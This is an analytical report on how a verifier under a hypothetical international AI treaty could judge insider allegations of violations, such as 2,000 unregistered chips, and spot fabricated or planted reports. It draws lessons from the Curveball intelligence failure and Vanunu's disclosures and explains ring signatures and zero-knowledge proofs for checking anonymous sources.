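# Assessing Insider Allegations of AI Treaty Violations and Detecting Planted Reports

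## What a verifier receives when an insider reports a violation

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states would promise to limit the building or use of AI systems. Verification means checking whether they keep that promise. Some of the evidence can come from satellites, cameras and chip inventories. It can also come from insiders, because a sizable violation needs engineers, electricians, buyers and managers, any of whom might talk.

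An insider is someone who has, or claims to have, direct access to the activity they report. The verifier is the international body, or the states acting through it, that judges whether the parties comply. The host state is the state on whose territory the alleged violation takes place. An insider reaches the verifier through a reporting channel, a route the parties agreed on beforehand. At first, the verifier receives only a claim, and perhaps some files, from a sender whose identity nobody has yet checked.

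No agreement limiting AI development is in force, and the latest steps towards one are modest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The governments used different names for the dialogue, with the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council an "AI" one (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions that involve AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).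 None of these commitments caps training runs or sets a quantity for inspectors to measure. Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. Most recently, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores what the two countries could and could not check about each other.

### What an agreement might limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would restrict AI training, chips and research. MIRI holds that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

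The size of a training run is measured roughly in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of computer arithmetic. Under the MIRI draft, states would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, would have exceeded them, since its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

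Under the chip rules, any connected set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (processors for AI work) would have to be in a facility that the state has declared. The state would also have to list the set in a register, with its location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. A set above that size that the state has not reported is an undeclared cluster.

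The research rules would cover better training methods, techniques for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Insiders matter most for detecting violations of these rules. A building full of chips draws power and needs deliveries, but Scher and colleagues concede that forbidden research might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. The lack of physical traces also makes a false accusation hard to refute.

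Under a narrower agreement, states might only require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. An insider would then be reporting that a developer faked a test.

### How three proposals use insiders

Three proposals from 2025 discuss a formal role for insiders, and they differ on how much verification can rely on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification, each of which should be able to catch a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power draw. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Much of the technical equipment does not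 exist yet, so states could use the personnel layers soonest.

The case for whistleblower programmes rests on the number of people that large AI projects involve. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. A secret cluster would also need builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and accountants. To give these people a chance to speak, Baker and colleagues propose that the host state regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, so that a visit doesn't single anyone out. There, they could compare their employer's declarations with what they know. A determined state could still confine the work to a small, vetted and closely watched group, and the automation of AI research may leave fewer witnesses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes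 unclear.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, conclude that whistleblowers are useful in relatively open domains, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. A state can keep forbidden work away from everyone in the whistleblower programme, staff it with loyalists, or threaten the families of people who might talk, and an outsider has no practical way to show that it has done none of these things. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had judged whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", citing strong precedent. For secret state projects, Harack, Trager and colleagues have the better argument, because precedents from company regulation are weak evidence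 about a military that picks its own staff and can jail them.

The MIRI draft still treats insiders as a key source of information, and it extends protection to employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. Parties would have to offer them asylum and safe passage, and confidentiality contracts would not bind them. The agreement's technical body would run secure channels, with anonymity for those who want it. It would pass what it receives to both the United States and China, so one of the recipients could be the accused government.

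All three groups write mainly about getting true reports out and say little about false ones. Baker and colleagues take up fake allegations in a footnote on rewards, where they suggest paying only for claims that someone can confirm independently. In their discussion of whistleblowers, Harack and colleagues worry about the violations that a programme would miss. Scher and colleagues would protect people who come forward "in good faith" with "credible information", which could also justify a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. Their twenty definitions include neither phrase, so somebody would have to decide what "credible" means after a report had already arrived.

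### An engineer's message

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and such a message comes in. The sender claims to be an engineer at a data centre that the host state has declared, and says the building also holds 2,000 H100-equivalent chips that are missing from the register. The sender attaches an inventory list, some internal emails and a photograph of the racks, and asks the verifier to keep their name secret.

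How serious would that be, if true? Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic and running at half their theoretical speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. The ban begins at 100 times that number, which would take the same 16 chips two years. The alleged cluster is 125 times larger, so:

7.3 days × 100 × (16 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 5.8 days

In about six days, the hidden chips could complete a training run large enough to fall under the ban. They would pass the 10^22 mark, where monitoring starts, in under an hour and a half, and the 10^23 limit for retraining older models in about 14 hours. These figures assume the chips run at half their theoretical speed, which Scher and colleagues describe as realistic but optimistic, and keeping 2,000 chips busy together is harder than keeping 16 busy. At a quarter of theoretical speed, the run would still take only about 12 days.

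It is also uncertain how easily a verifier could find a cluster of 2,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. These chips are reportedly inside a known data centre, so a satellite picture of the building would not support the allegation. At 2025 prices they would cost roughly $60 million, which is little for a government or a large company. Because the draft puts declared clusters under continuous monitoring, the engineer is in effect also alleging that somebody has deceived the inspectors or kept them out of a room.

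### Five things the message could be

It could be true: the chips are there, the register omits them, and the engineer has seen them.

The engineer could also be honest but mistaken. Under the draft's rules, a state may move chips once it has given 14 days' notice and received approval, but it only has to update the register every 90 days. A lawful delivery might be in the hall for weeks before it appeared in the register, and an engineer who compared the racks with an old copy would find 2,000 chips too many.

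The engineer may also be a fabricator, a source who invents information for personal reasons such as money, asylum or attention. A notorious example is Curveball, an Iraqi asylum seeker whose invented account of weapons laboratories became part of the American case for war in 2003. The MIRI draft offers insiders asylum, and Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, both of which would attract fabricators as well as genuine insiders.

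A rival state could be behind the message. A planted report is a false allegation that a state or its agents arrange for someone to deliver as if it came from a genuine insider. The state might want to get foreign inspectors into a competitor's data centre, or to discredit the agreement with a public accusation that later turns out to be false. The person who delivers the report may really work at the site, so a genuine staff badge would not rule out a planted report.

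Finally, the package could mix genuine material with forgeries. If the emails and the photograph are real but the inventory list is forged, each successful check on the real items makes the list seem more credible than it should. A rival state might build such a package, but so might a sincere employee who has seen the chips, lacks proof and forges the list to strengthen the report. Exposing the forgery would therefore not show that the hall is empty, because the claim it was meant to support could still be true.

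The distinctions matter because the senders will behave differently under questioning. An honest engineer who has misread a register will usually help find the mistake. A fabricator has reason to change the story to fit what the questions reveal, and a state can manufacture a missing document.

### How often reports are false

Nobody knows how often each of these would occur under an AI agreement. The closest recent data are in Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and recorded 58 facts about each. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Only four of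 the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it.

Beri and Baker state that all 30 of their cases are successful disclosures, so a verifier cannot use them to estimate what share of reports is false. Nor can a verifier use them to build a profile of the trustworthy source. Genuine whistleblowers tend to be insiders with moral motives, but knowing this helps only if false sources look different, and an intelligence service that plants a source would choose or coach one to fit. Beri and Baker think their anonymity figure of 13% is too low for whistleblowers in general, because a case with an anonymous source is less likely to become famous. A verifier should therefore expect well over 13% of reports to be anonymous.

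The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, accepts all tips. It received about 24,980 in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, roughly one award for every 530 tips. The ratio doesn't measure how many tipsters lied, because an award requires a penalty and an accurate tip may not lead to one, but it gives an idea of how much sifting the office must do. Critics of the programme put its staff at 30 to 50 people, or about 500 to 830 tips per person per year.

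In the 30 cases, wrongdoing that was continuous and had a known end date lasted a median of three years, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for corporate fraud, but if the engineer took nearly that long, a six-day training run would be long over. The verifier would have a better chance of finding the chips still in the building.

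### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can err by acting on a false report or by dismissing a true one. If it acts on a false report, inspectors search a facility needlessly, the host state risks exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement, and whoever sent the report learns that the deception works. False reports can also weaken compliance over time. Beri and Baker point out that if false tips against companies succeed often enough, a company will expect punishment whether or not it obeys the rules, and so has less reason to obey them. The same should hold for states, which can also withdraw from the agreement.

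Dismissing a true report lets the violation continue and discourages other insiders from reporting. In at least 40% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report. If an engineer risks prison to report a violation and then hears nothing, colleagues who find out will see those doubts confirmed.

With the same evidence, a verifier that demands more proof before acting will investigate fewer fabricated reports but also set aside more genuine ones. Waiting for proof also carries a risk, because a banned run that takes six days could finish in the meantime. How much proof to require depends on which outcome one fears more. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and on that view a series of pointless inspections is a minor harm. A government that thinks the agreement's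 collapse amid false accusations is the more likely disaster would require much more proof.

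## What was skipped in the Curveball case

Curveball is the best-documented case of a government acting on an insider's false report. Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, was a chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq had built germ factories on trucks. President Bush later appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons. Its 2005 report spent some thirty pages on the biological claims, but the commissioners interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), a Los Angeles Times investigation for which five senior German intelligence officials spoke anonymously, gives the fullest account of the German side.

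### A source nobody vetted

Curveball flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and would face prison or worse at home. Once he was in a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story. He said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological agents, and he named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them. Officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 with help from chemists and biologists.

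The change of story at that point was a reason to look into his past, though it didn't prove he was lying, since a real weapons engineer might well keep quiet in front of an immigration clerk. Drogin and Goetz report that the BND never tried to investigate his past. But DefenceTalk's *Defector Admits Fabricating Crucial Iraq WMD Intel Report* says that Curveball gave a different account in 2011, in which the BND confronted him with denials from his former boss, he backed down, and the Germans continued to take him seriously.

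The BND refused to let American officers interview Curveball, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English, so his account reached Washington second-hand. The interviewers mostly used Arabic and a translator, with some English and later some German. The BND summarised the interviews in German, and a Munich team from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated the summaries and then summarised them again. The DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects information from human sources for the Pentagon, sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball in under two years.

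Curveball's account changed as it passed from the BND to British and American officials. He had spoken only of a liquid slurry, unsuitable for warheads, but the British read the BND's incomplete reports and assumed that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents. American officials believed that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians, but his BND supervisor told Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had only heard rumours of an accident. Transcripts might have settled the point. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked for them in late January 2003, days before it needed them, but the BND would not hand them over, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007).

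Defense HUMINT officials saw their service as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether the source was reliable. The commissioners called this a major failure, for reasons that apply well beyond Iraq. Analysts can judge from a written report whether a story is consistent, technically possible and the kind of thing the source could have known, but they can't tell whether the person ever held the job, what the person wants, or whether a hostile service controls them. That half of source validation falls to the people who handle sources. It is harder when a foreign service controls access to the source, but CIA operations officers routinely attempt it even then.

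### Warnings that analysts explained away

One American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000, a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA checked him for signs of exposure to a germ agent. The blood test was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover. In early 2001, the BND complained that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002, British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

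The CIA's weapons analysts took all this as evidence that he was unstable, as many defectors are, and went on believing his reports. That was a reasonable reading of the hangover. His English was more serious, because it meant that the BND had given a false reason for refusing access to him, and the Americans were relying on the BND for nearly everything they knew about him.

Curveball said that in 1997 he had helped assemble a truck-mounted unit at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses southeast of Baghdad, and that trucks could enter the building at either end. The best evidence against him was a wall across the trucks' path, which two foreign services pointed out in satellite images in 2001. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. When images of another site did not show the mobile units that a second source had reported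 there, they again assumed concealment. A CIA memorandum even treated "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors as a sign that the units were well hidden.

It was reasonable to begin by thinking that Iraq might be hiding something. It had hidden a large germ-weapons programme until 1995, when UN inspectors produced evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected. Iraq then admitted to having made about 30,000 litres of agents, far more than American analysts had estimated. One UN inspector had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq might use mobile factories, and in 1994 inspectors stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. However, if analysts treat an empty site as proof that the weapons are well hidden, no observation can count against the source.

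### One source presented as several

American assessments became more certain although the evidence had not changed. In December 2000, analysts wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001, they wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three. A year later, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US agencies, concluded with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Drogin and Goetz found no new intelligence behind the 2001 claim. Analysts had calculated how much seven mobile laboratories could produce running continuously for six months, but Curveball claimed to have seen only one laboratory.

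The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to multiple sources. The commission examined these sources individually, and the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, re-examined them.

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled them all in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled it |
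| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1, in early 2002 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but agencies kept using his report |
| A fourth source | 1 | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

Drogin and Goetz call all three supporting sources frauds, but in the commission's public account only the exile group's man is clearly a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a warning about him but did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning. By July 2002 they were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate and the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell gave to the UN in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the warning attended two meetings on the speech without realising that the material came from this man.

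The Germans and the Americans also reassured each other. BND officials say their US colleagues kept telling them that three or four sources backed Curveball up. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said in a 2005 statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists that Germany's permission to publish the information had suggested to the CIA that the BND trusted it.

The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it as a judgement of the man. The MIRI draft does not define "credible information", so readers could misunderstand that phrase in the same way.

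### Who warned whom

In the autumn of 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German called Curveball crazy and possibly a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny saying so. George Tenet, the CIA's director, writes in his memoir that years later the German denied having used the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Drumheller says he passed the warning to three offices but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources.

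On 19 December his group chief, whom Prados names as Margaret Henoch, argued heatedly with one of the weapons analysts. Henoch said that Curveball's reporting had improved markedly over time and then tailed off once he had the right to stay in Germany. The analyst answered that the reporting was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. At one meeting, the analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, and Henoch retorted that he had got them there too. McLaughlin's assistant, who had called the December meeting, deferred to the analyst.

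Accounts of what happened next conflict. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in person, shortly before Powell's speech, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and it isn't in his calendar. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet recalls asking only for a phone number. The BND's president had written to Tenet in December, repeating that the Americans could not see Curveball, but Tenet says the letter never reached him.

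McLaughlin's strongest argument is that nobody wrote a formal notice after the lunch, and that one would have led the agency to withdraw the reports, perhaps before the October estimate came out. But on 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany did cable that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and Drumheller then wrote to McLaughlin's assistant that the BND could not vouch for it. The commissioners were confident that McLaughlin heard about the doubts in some form, but less sure that he heard the details. Criticism of Curveball had grown milder as officers put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. The commissioners found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the criticism at all.

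The German officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had always described the information as unproven. They said this after the case had collapsed, and the BND had earlier sent mixed signals. It took part in a 2001 conference at which officers from four countries judged the core of the reporting reliable, and it let the Americans use the material publicly.

### The laboratory that "works"

After the December argument, McLaughlin's assistant wrote a memorandum listing reasons to trust Curveball. One was "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)." McLaughlin himself stated more cautiously that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes as workable engineering designs.

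Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that the contractors had apparently only made drawings. Graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, drew three vehicles for the CIA, and Powell later showed the pictures at the UN. As far as Leitenberg could establish, nobody assembled the equipment or produced an agent, or even a harmless substitute. He thinks the artists worked from what the CIA and Battelle believed such a vehicle would need, whereas Drogin and Goetz report that CIA artists started from Curveball's crude sketches. If Leitenberg is right, the drawings did not test Curveball's account. Another contractor did start building a mock-up in September 2001, almost certainly to train special forces, and Leitenberg can't rule out that CIA officials were reassured by it.

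Even a working replica would have shown only that germ trucks were possible, not that Iraq had any. A chemical engineer can describe a workable fermenter without having seen one on a truck. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 90% of genuine witnesses and 60% of fabricators with Curveball's training would describe a workable design. Such a description would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as probable if the allegation were true as if it were false, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who had thought the trucks 20% likely should now think them about 27% likely. "High confidence" would require believing that fabricators rarely produce a plausible design, but Curveball produced one despite having finished last in his engineering class.

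Correct details about places have the same weakness. Henoch argued that they showed only that Curveball had been there, not what went on inside.

### Three and a half hours at Djerf al Nadaf

Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and cited an eyewitness to the mobile factories. Three days later, UN inspectors searched the warehouse that Curveball had described. They were well practised, as their organisation, UNMOVIC (2003), had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice at about 350 sites since late November.

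Drogin and Goetz report that the doors were locked, so a microbiologist, Rocco Casagrande, climbed onto a UN vehicle, crawled in through a metal flap and climbed over a huge pile of corn. He scraped residue from cracks in the floor and holes in the wall, and took another sample from a discarded shower basin outside. Tests for bacterial and viral DNA came back negative. A British inspector looked for the entrances at the two ends of the building and found no garage doors. A solid six-foot wall surrounded most of the building.

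The negative samples are weak evidence, because the alleged accident was more than four years old and the trucks could have been moved. The wall and the missing doors are much stronger evidence, because trucks could not have used the building as Curveball had described. Drogin and Goetz say that the visit proved he had lied. Iraq might still have altered the building, but the Iraq Survey Group's later findings made that very hard to believe. In six visits, the group found continuous sheet metal at both ends with no trace of former doors, and it determined that the walls were standing by 1997, when the unit was supposedly inside.

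The IAEA (2003) announced on 10 February that UN biological teams had also inspected a seed plant near An Nu'maniyah, another area Curveball had named. On 7 March, two weeks before the invasion began, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that searches had found "no evidence" of mobile production.

This changed little, partly because the analysts already had an explanation for empty sites that also covered this one. Powell had made the accusation in front of the world, which made it harder to withdraw. Nothing in the commission's account suggests that anyone had decided beforehand what the inspectors would have to find for the CIA to drop Curveball. The decision to go to war may also no longer have depended on him. When the specialist who had met Curveball repeated his doubts just before the speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball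 had said. The supervisor later called this a personal opinion. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that the commissioners found no evidence that policymakers pressed analysts to change their judgements, but did find a climate that discouraged scepticism.

### The checks, fourteen months late

In the spring of 2003, coalition forces found two trailers full of equipment. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said some parts resembled the equipment he had described. The CIA and DIA declared the trailers germ factories, but they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

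That summer and autumn, CIA-led investigators in Baghdad ran the background checks that nobody had run in 2000. The supposed designers of the mobile programme did not know who Curveball was. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began, and travel records confirmed that he was abroad during the 1998 accident. The analyst who led the investigation had been one of Curveball's firmest believers. When he argued that the agency had to admit its mistake, his director accused him of "making waves", and he lost his post.

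The BND let a CIA officer question Curveball in March 2004. The officer showed him satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf, and Curveball could not explain the wall. By the end of the first week, the officer had concluded that Curveball was lying. The CIA recalled the reports in May, after spending more than a month tracking them down. Before the war, the personnel file and the former colleagues were out of reach in Baghdad. But the question about the wall could have been asked as early as 2001, and in the autumn of 2002 the BND had agreed to take written questions from the CIA.

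In 2011, Curveball publicly admitted the fabrication and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein (Chulov and Pidd, 2011, *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*). The CIA believed he had wanted permanent asylum, which fits the timing of his cooperation better. Its investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him, so his case counts as fabrication rather than a planted report.

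### What a verifier should do, and in what order

The Curveball case suggests the following steps, in order, for assessing the engineer's report of 2,000 unregistered chips. The early ones take little effort and can resolve the allegation before anyone asks for an inspection.

1. Interview the engineer directly, in a language they speak well, and keep the recording. If a government relays the story but will not produce the engineer, treat it as that government's claim.
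2. Confirm the job and the dates from records that the engineer did not supply.
3. Separate what the engineer saw from what colleagues said. Curveball had visited only one of the six sites he named.
4. Compare the account with the building, and put any mismatch to the engineer before inventing an explanation for it.
5. Trace every supporting report to its origin, and find out whether anyone has withdrawn it.
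6. Attach the doubts to the allegation in writing, so that whoever decides on an inspection reads both together.
7. Before inspectors leave, write down which findings would count against the allegation.

Not all of the commission's lessons suit an international body. The commissioners thought that CIA leaders should have pushed Germany harder for access to Curveball, even if that damaged relations between the services. A verifier has no such alliance to draw on, but the parties could agree in advance that nobody may use a source whom the verifier has not met. The verifier would also have the right to send people into the building, which the CIA lacked.

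Sharing doubts about Curveball more widely would have helped inside the CIA. But under the MIRI draft, insiders' reports go to both Washington and Beijing, and frank details like those about Curveball's job, movements and drinking could reveal to the accused government who talked. The verifier would have to circulate its judgement of the source without the details behind it. It would also find a mistake harder to recall. The CIA sent a notice to its own stations, but a verifier that had accused a state in front of the other parties would have to retract the accusation in front of them too.

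The American agencies also all suspected the same adversary. A verifier's staff would come from rival states, with some eager to believe the engineer and others eager not to, so telling them all to be more sceptical would mostly help whichever side had something to hide. Hussein Kamil, like Curveball, was a defector, and his departure helped force Iraq to admit to a real weapons programme.

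## Confirm who the insider is and what they could have seen

A source can be who they claim to be and still not have seen what they report. Curveball really was an Iraqi chemical engineer, but he was abroad during the accident that American officials thought he had witnessed. A verifier therefore has to check separately whether the source works where they say they do, whether the job gave them access to the room they describe, and whether they saw the chips themselves or heard about them from someone else. A payroll record can confirm the job and an entry log can confirm visits to the room, but usually only questioning will show what the source saw there.

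If the engineer who reports 2,000 unregistered chips wants to stay anonymous, it is hard to confirm even that they hold the job they claim. The obvious way is to ask the employer, but that would reveal that somebody had talked.

### Checking a job without alerting the employer

Baker and colleagues suggest two quieter checks, which are searching for a person's publications and social media and testing whether they have the knowledge their role requires. They proposed these for catching impostors whom a host state sends to the verifier in place of its real staff, but both also work on a volunteer. The verifier should look up the whole workforce, not just one name, because some networking sites tell members who has viewed their profile.

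Public records of a person's work are most useful for checking researchers. A data-centre technician may never have published anything, and an intelligence service can invent a career online. Questions about the job are better, provided they concern details specific to the site. Anyone can get a good explanation of liquid cooling from a chatbot, but not the name of the contractor who services the chillers or what went wrong in the last power cut. The verifier also has to know the answers already, from inspections or other staff, or it is only testing how fluently the person talks.

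An insider's role also limits what they could plausibly know. Baker and colleagues count security guards among those who would notice an undeclared cluster. A faked safety test would be visible mainly to the researchers who worked on it and the officials who ordered it. So a guard who reports unfamiliar racks is believable, but one who reports what a model was trained to do should explain how they found out.

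Tools such as Tor hide a message in transit, but they can't protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. Meeting in person is safest at the verifier's own office, where the host state would regularly send staff. Baker and colleagues would make every visit the same length, so that nobody watching the door could tell who had stayed to talk. But Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each employ around 100,000 people, too many to send, and an engineer the host doesn't send has no innocent reason to go.

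### Signing as one of 200

Mathematical methods can also show that a report comes from inside a group without showing which member wrote it. One is the ring signature, which Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2001) proposed in *How to Leak a Secret*. Their example is a cabinet minister who wants to leak a story about the prime minister. With an ordinary digital signature, the minister could convince a journalist only by revealing their name, and nobody would believe an anonymous message.

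It relies on pairs of keys. Anyone can look up a person's public key and use it to scramble a number, but only the matching secret key can unscramble it. Suppose the engineer wants to sign as one of 200 employees:

1. The engineer collects the public keys of 199 colleagues, who need not agree or even know, and adds their own.
2. Software condenses the report into a short code, *k*, which it uses as the key for an encryption step, *E*.
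3. The software picks a random starting number, *v*, and a random number *x* for each colleague. It scrambles each *x* with that colleague's public key to get a number *y*.
4. It combines *v* with the first *y* and encrypts the result, combines that with the second *y* and encrypts again, and so on round the ring. The chain has to end on the same *v* it started from. Since the other 199 values are already fixed, only one value of the engineer's own *y* will make that happen.
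5. The engineer unscrambles that *y* with their secret key to get the last *x*.
6. The engineer sends the report with all 200 public keys, *v* and the 200 values of *x*.

For a ring of three people, the condition in step 4 is

*E*ₖ(*y*₃ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₂ ⊕ *E*ₖ(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*))) = *v*

where ⊕ means combining two numbers bit by bit. The verifier scrambles every *x* again, which needs only public keys, and checks that the chain returns to *v*. Nobody could feasibly have closed the chain without one of the 200 secret keys. If someone changes a word of the report, *k* changes and the chain no longer closes. All the *x* values look equally random, so even with unlimited computing power the verifier can't do better than a 1-in-200 guess at the signer.

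The contents of the report may reduce the number of possible sources much further. If only six people could open the attached inventory list, the engineer must be one of those six. The method also requires colleagues who already have public keys, as many programmers do but few electricians. An employer that issues the keys could add keys for invented staff or keep copies of the secret keys. Anyone who steals or borrows a secret key can also sign with it.

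Nobody can tell whether two ordinary ring signatures came from the same person, so one engineer could send five reports that look like they came from five witnesses. A verifier should insist on linkable ring signatures, which show when the same key has signed twice.

Rivest and colleagues also describe a variant that would suit a nervous source, in which the engineer includes the verifier's public key in the ring. The verifier knows that it did not sign the report, so an employee must have. If the report leaks, the host state can't be sure that the verifier didn't make it up. But for the same reason, the verifier can't use the signature to convince the other parties.

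### Proving a work address without showing it

Most office staff have no signing key, but they do have a work email address. When a service such as a conference website sends an email, its server normally attaches a digital signature that covers the recipient's address. Anyone can check this signature against a key the service publishes. An employee who has kept such an email could therefore show that it went to an address at the company, but handing over the email would reveal the employee's name.

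A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it proves a statement true without revealing anything else. The engineer's software takes the saved email as a private input and produces a proof that the service's signature is valid, that the address ends in the company's domain, and that the proof belongs to this report. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the email. It should also require the proof to reveal the email's date, since a person who left the company three years ago may still have old messages.

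An outsider who has stolen the email file could produce the same proof, as could an administrator with access to everyone's inbox. The domain usually covers a whole company, so the proof doesn't show that someone works at a particular data centre. A government that controls the company could also create an address for a planted source. Both methods screen out outsiders with little effort, which matters if a channel receives thousands of tips, but they can't detect whether a real employee is lying.

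### How the Sunday Times tested Vanunu

In 1986 a London newspaper had to check Mordechai Vanunu's claim that Israel was making nuclear weapons underground at its nuclear centre near Dimona, which no inspector could visit. Vanunu had been a technician there from November 1976 to October 1985, according to the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. He had secretly taken about 60 photographs at the site.

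The Sunday Times had reason to be careful. Wilson (2012), in *British journalism's greatest ever scoops*, recalls that forged diaries of Adolf Hitler had fooled the paper three years earlier. In *The Vanunu I knew was naive, confused, an easy target*, Fallon, who was acting editor at the time, remembers four theories about Vanunu: that he was a spy for Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service), an Arab plant, a con man or genuine.

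The newspaper sent Peter Hounam, a reporter with a background in physics, to question Vanunu in Sydney for almost two weeks. Andrew Neil, who edited the newspaper, says in *Andrew Neil on Peter Hounam* that it also showed the testimony to a nuclear expert and checked Vanunu's account of his life in Israel before flying him to London. Vanunu was questioned there for nearly three more weeks. Hounam had found some holes in the story but thought it stood up.

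Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, then interviewed Vanunu for three days. In a statement quoted in Unlikely Stories, Barnaby says he kept asking the same questions in different ways and at different times. According to The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986), Barnaby was persuaded because Vanunu knew the details of the processes he had worked on and could give exact flow rates for the liquid passing through the plant. The photographs and a transcript convinced Theodore Taylor, a veteran American bomb designer. Israel refused to comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

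The gaps in Vanunu's knowledge also made his account more credible. Hounam writes in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* that Vanunu was candid about what he didn't know. Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004) quotes Barnaby's later statement that Vanunu had "precisely the sort of knowledge that you would expect a technician to have". Barnaby was arguing at the time that Vanunu was no longer a security risk, which gave him a reason to play down what Vanunu knew, but his description agrees with Hounam's. Curveball's reporting, by contrast, had improved as the interviews went on.

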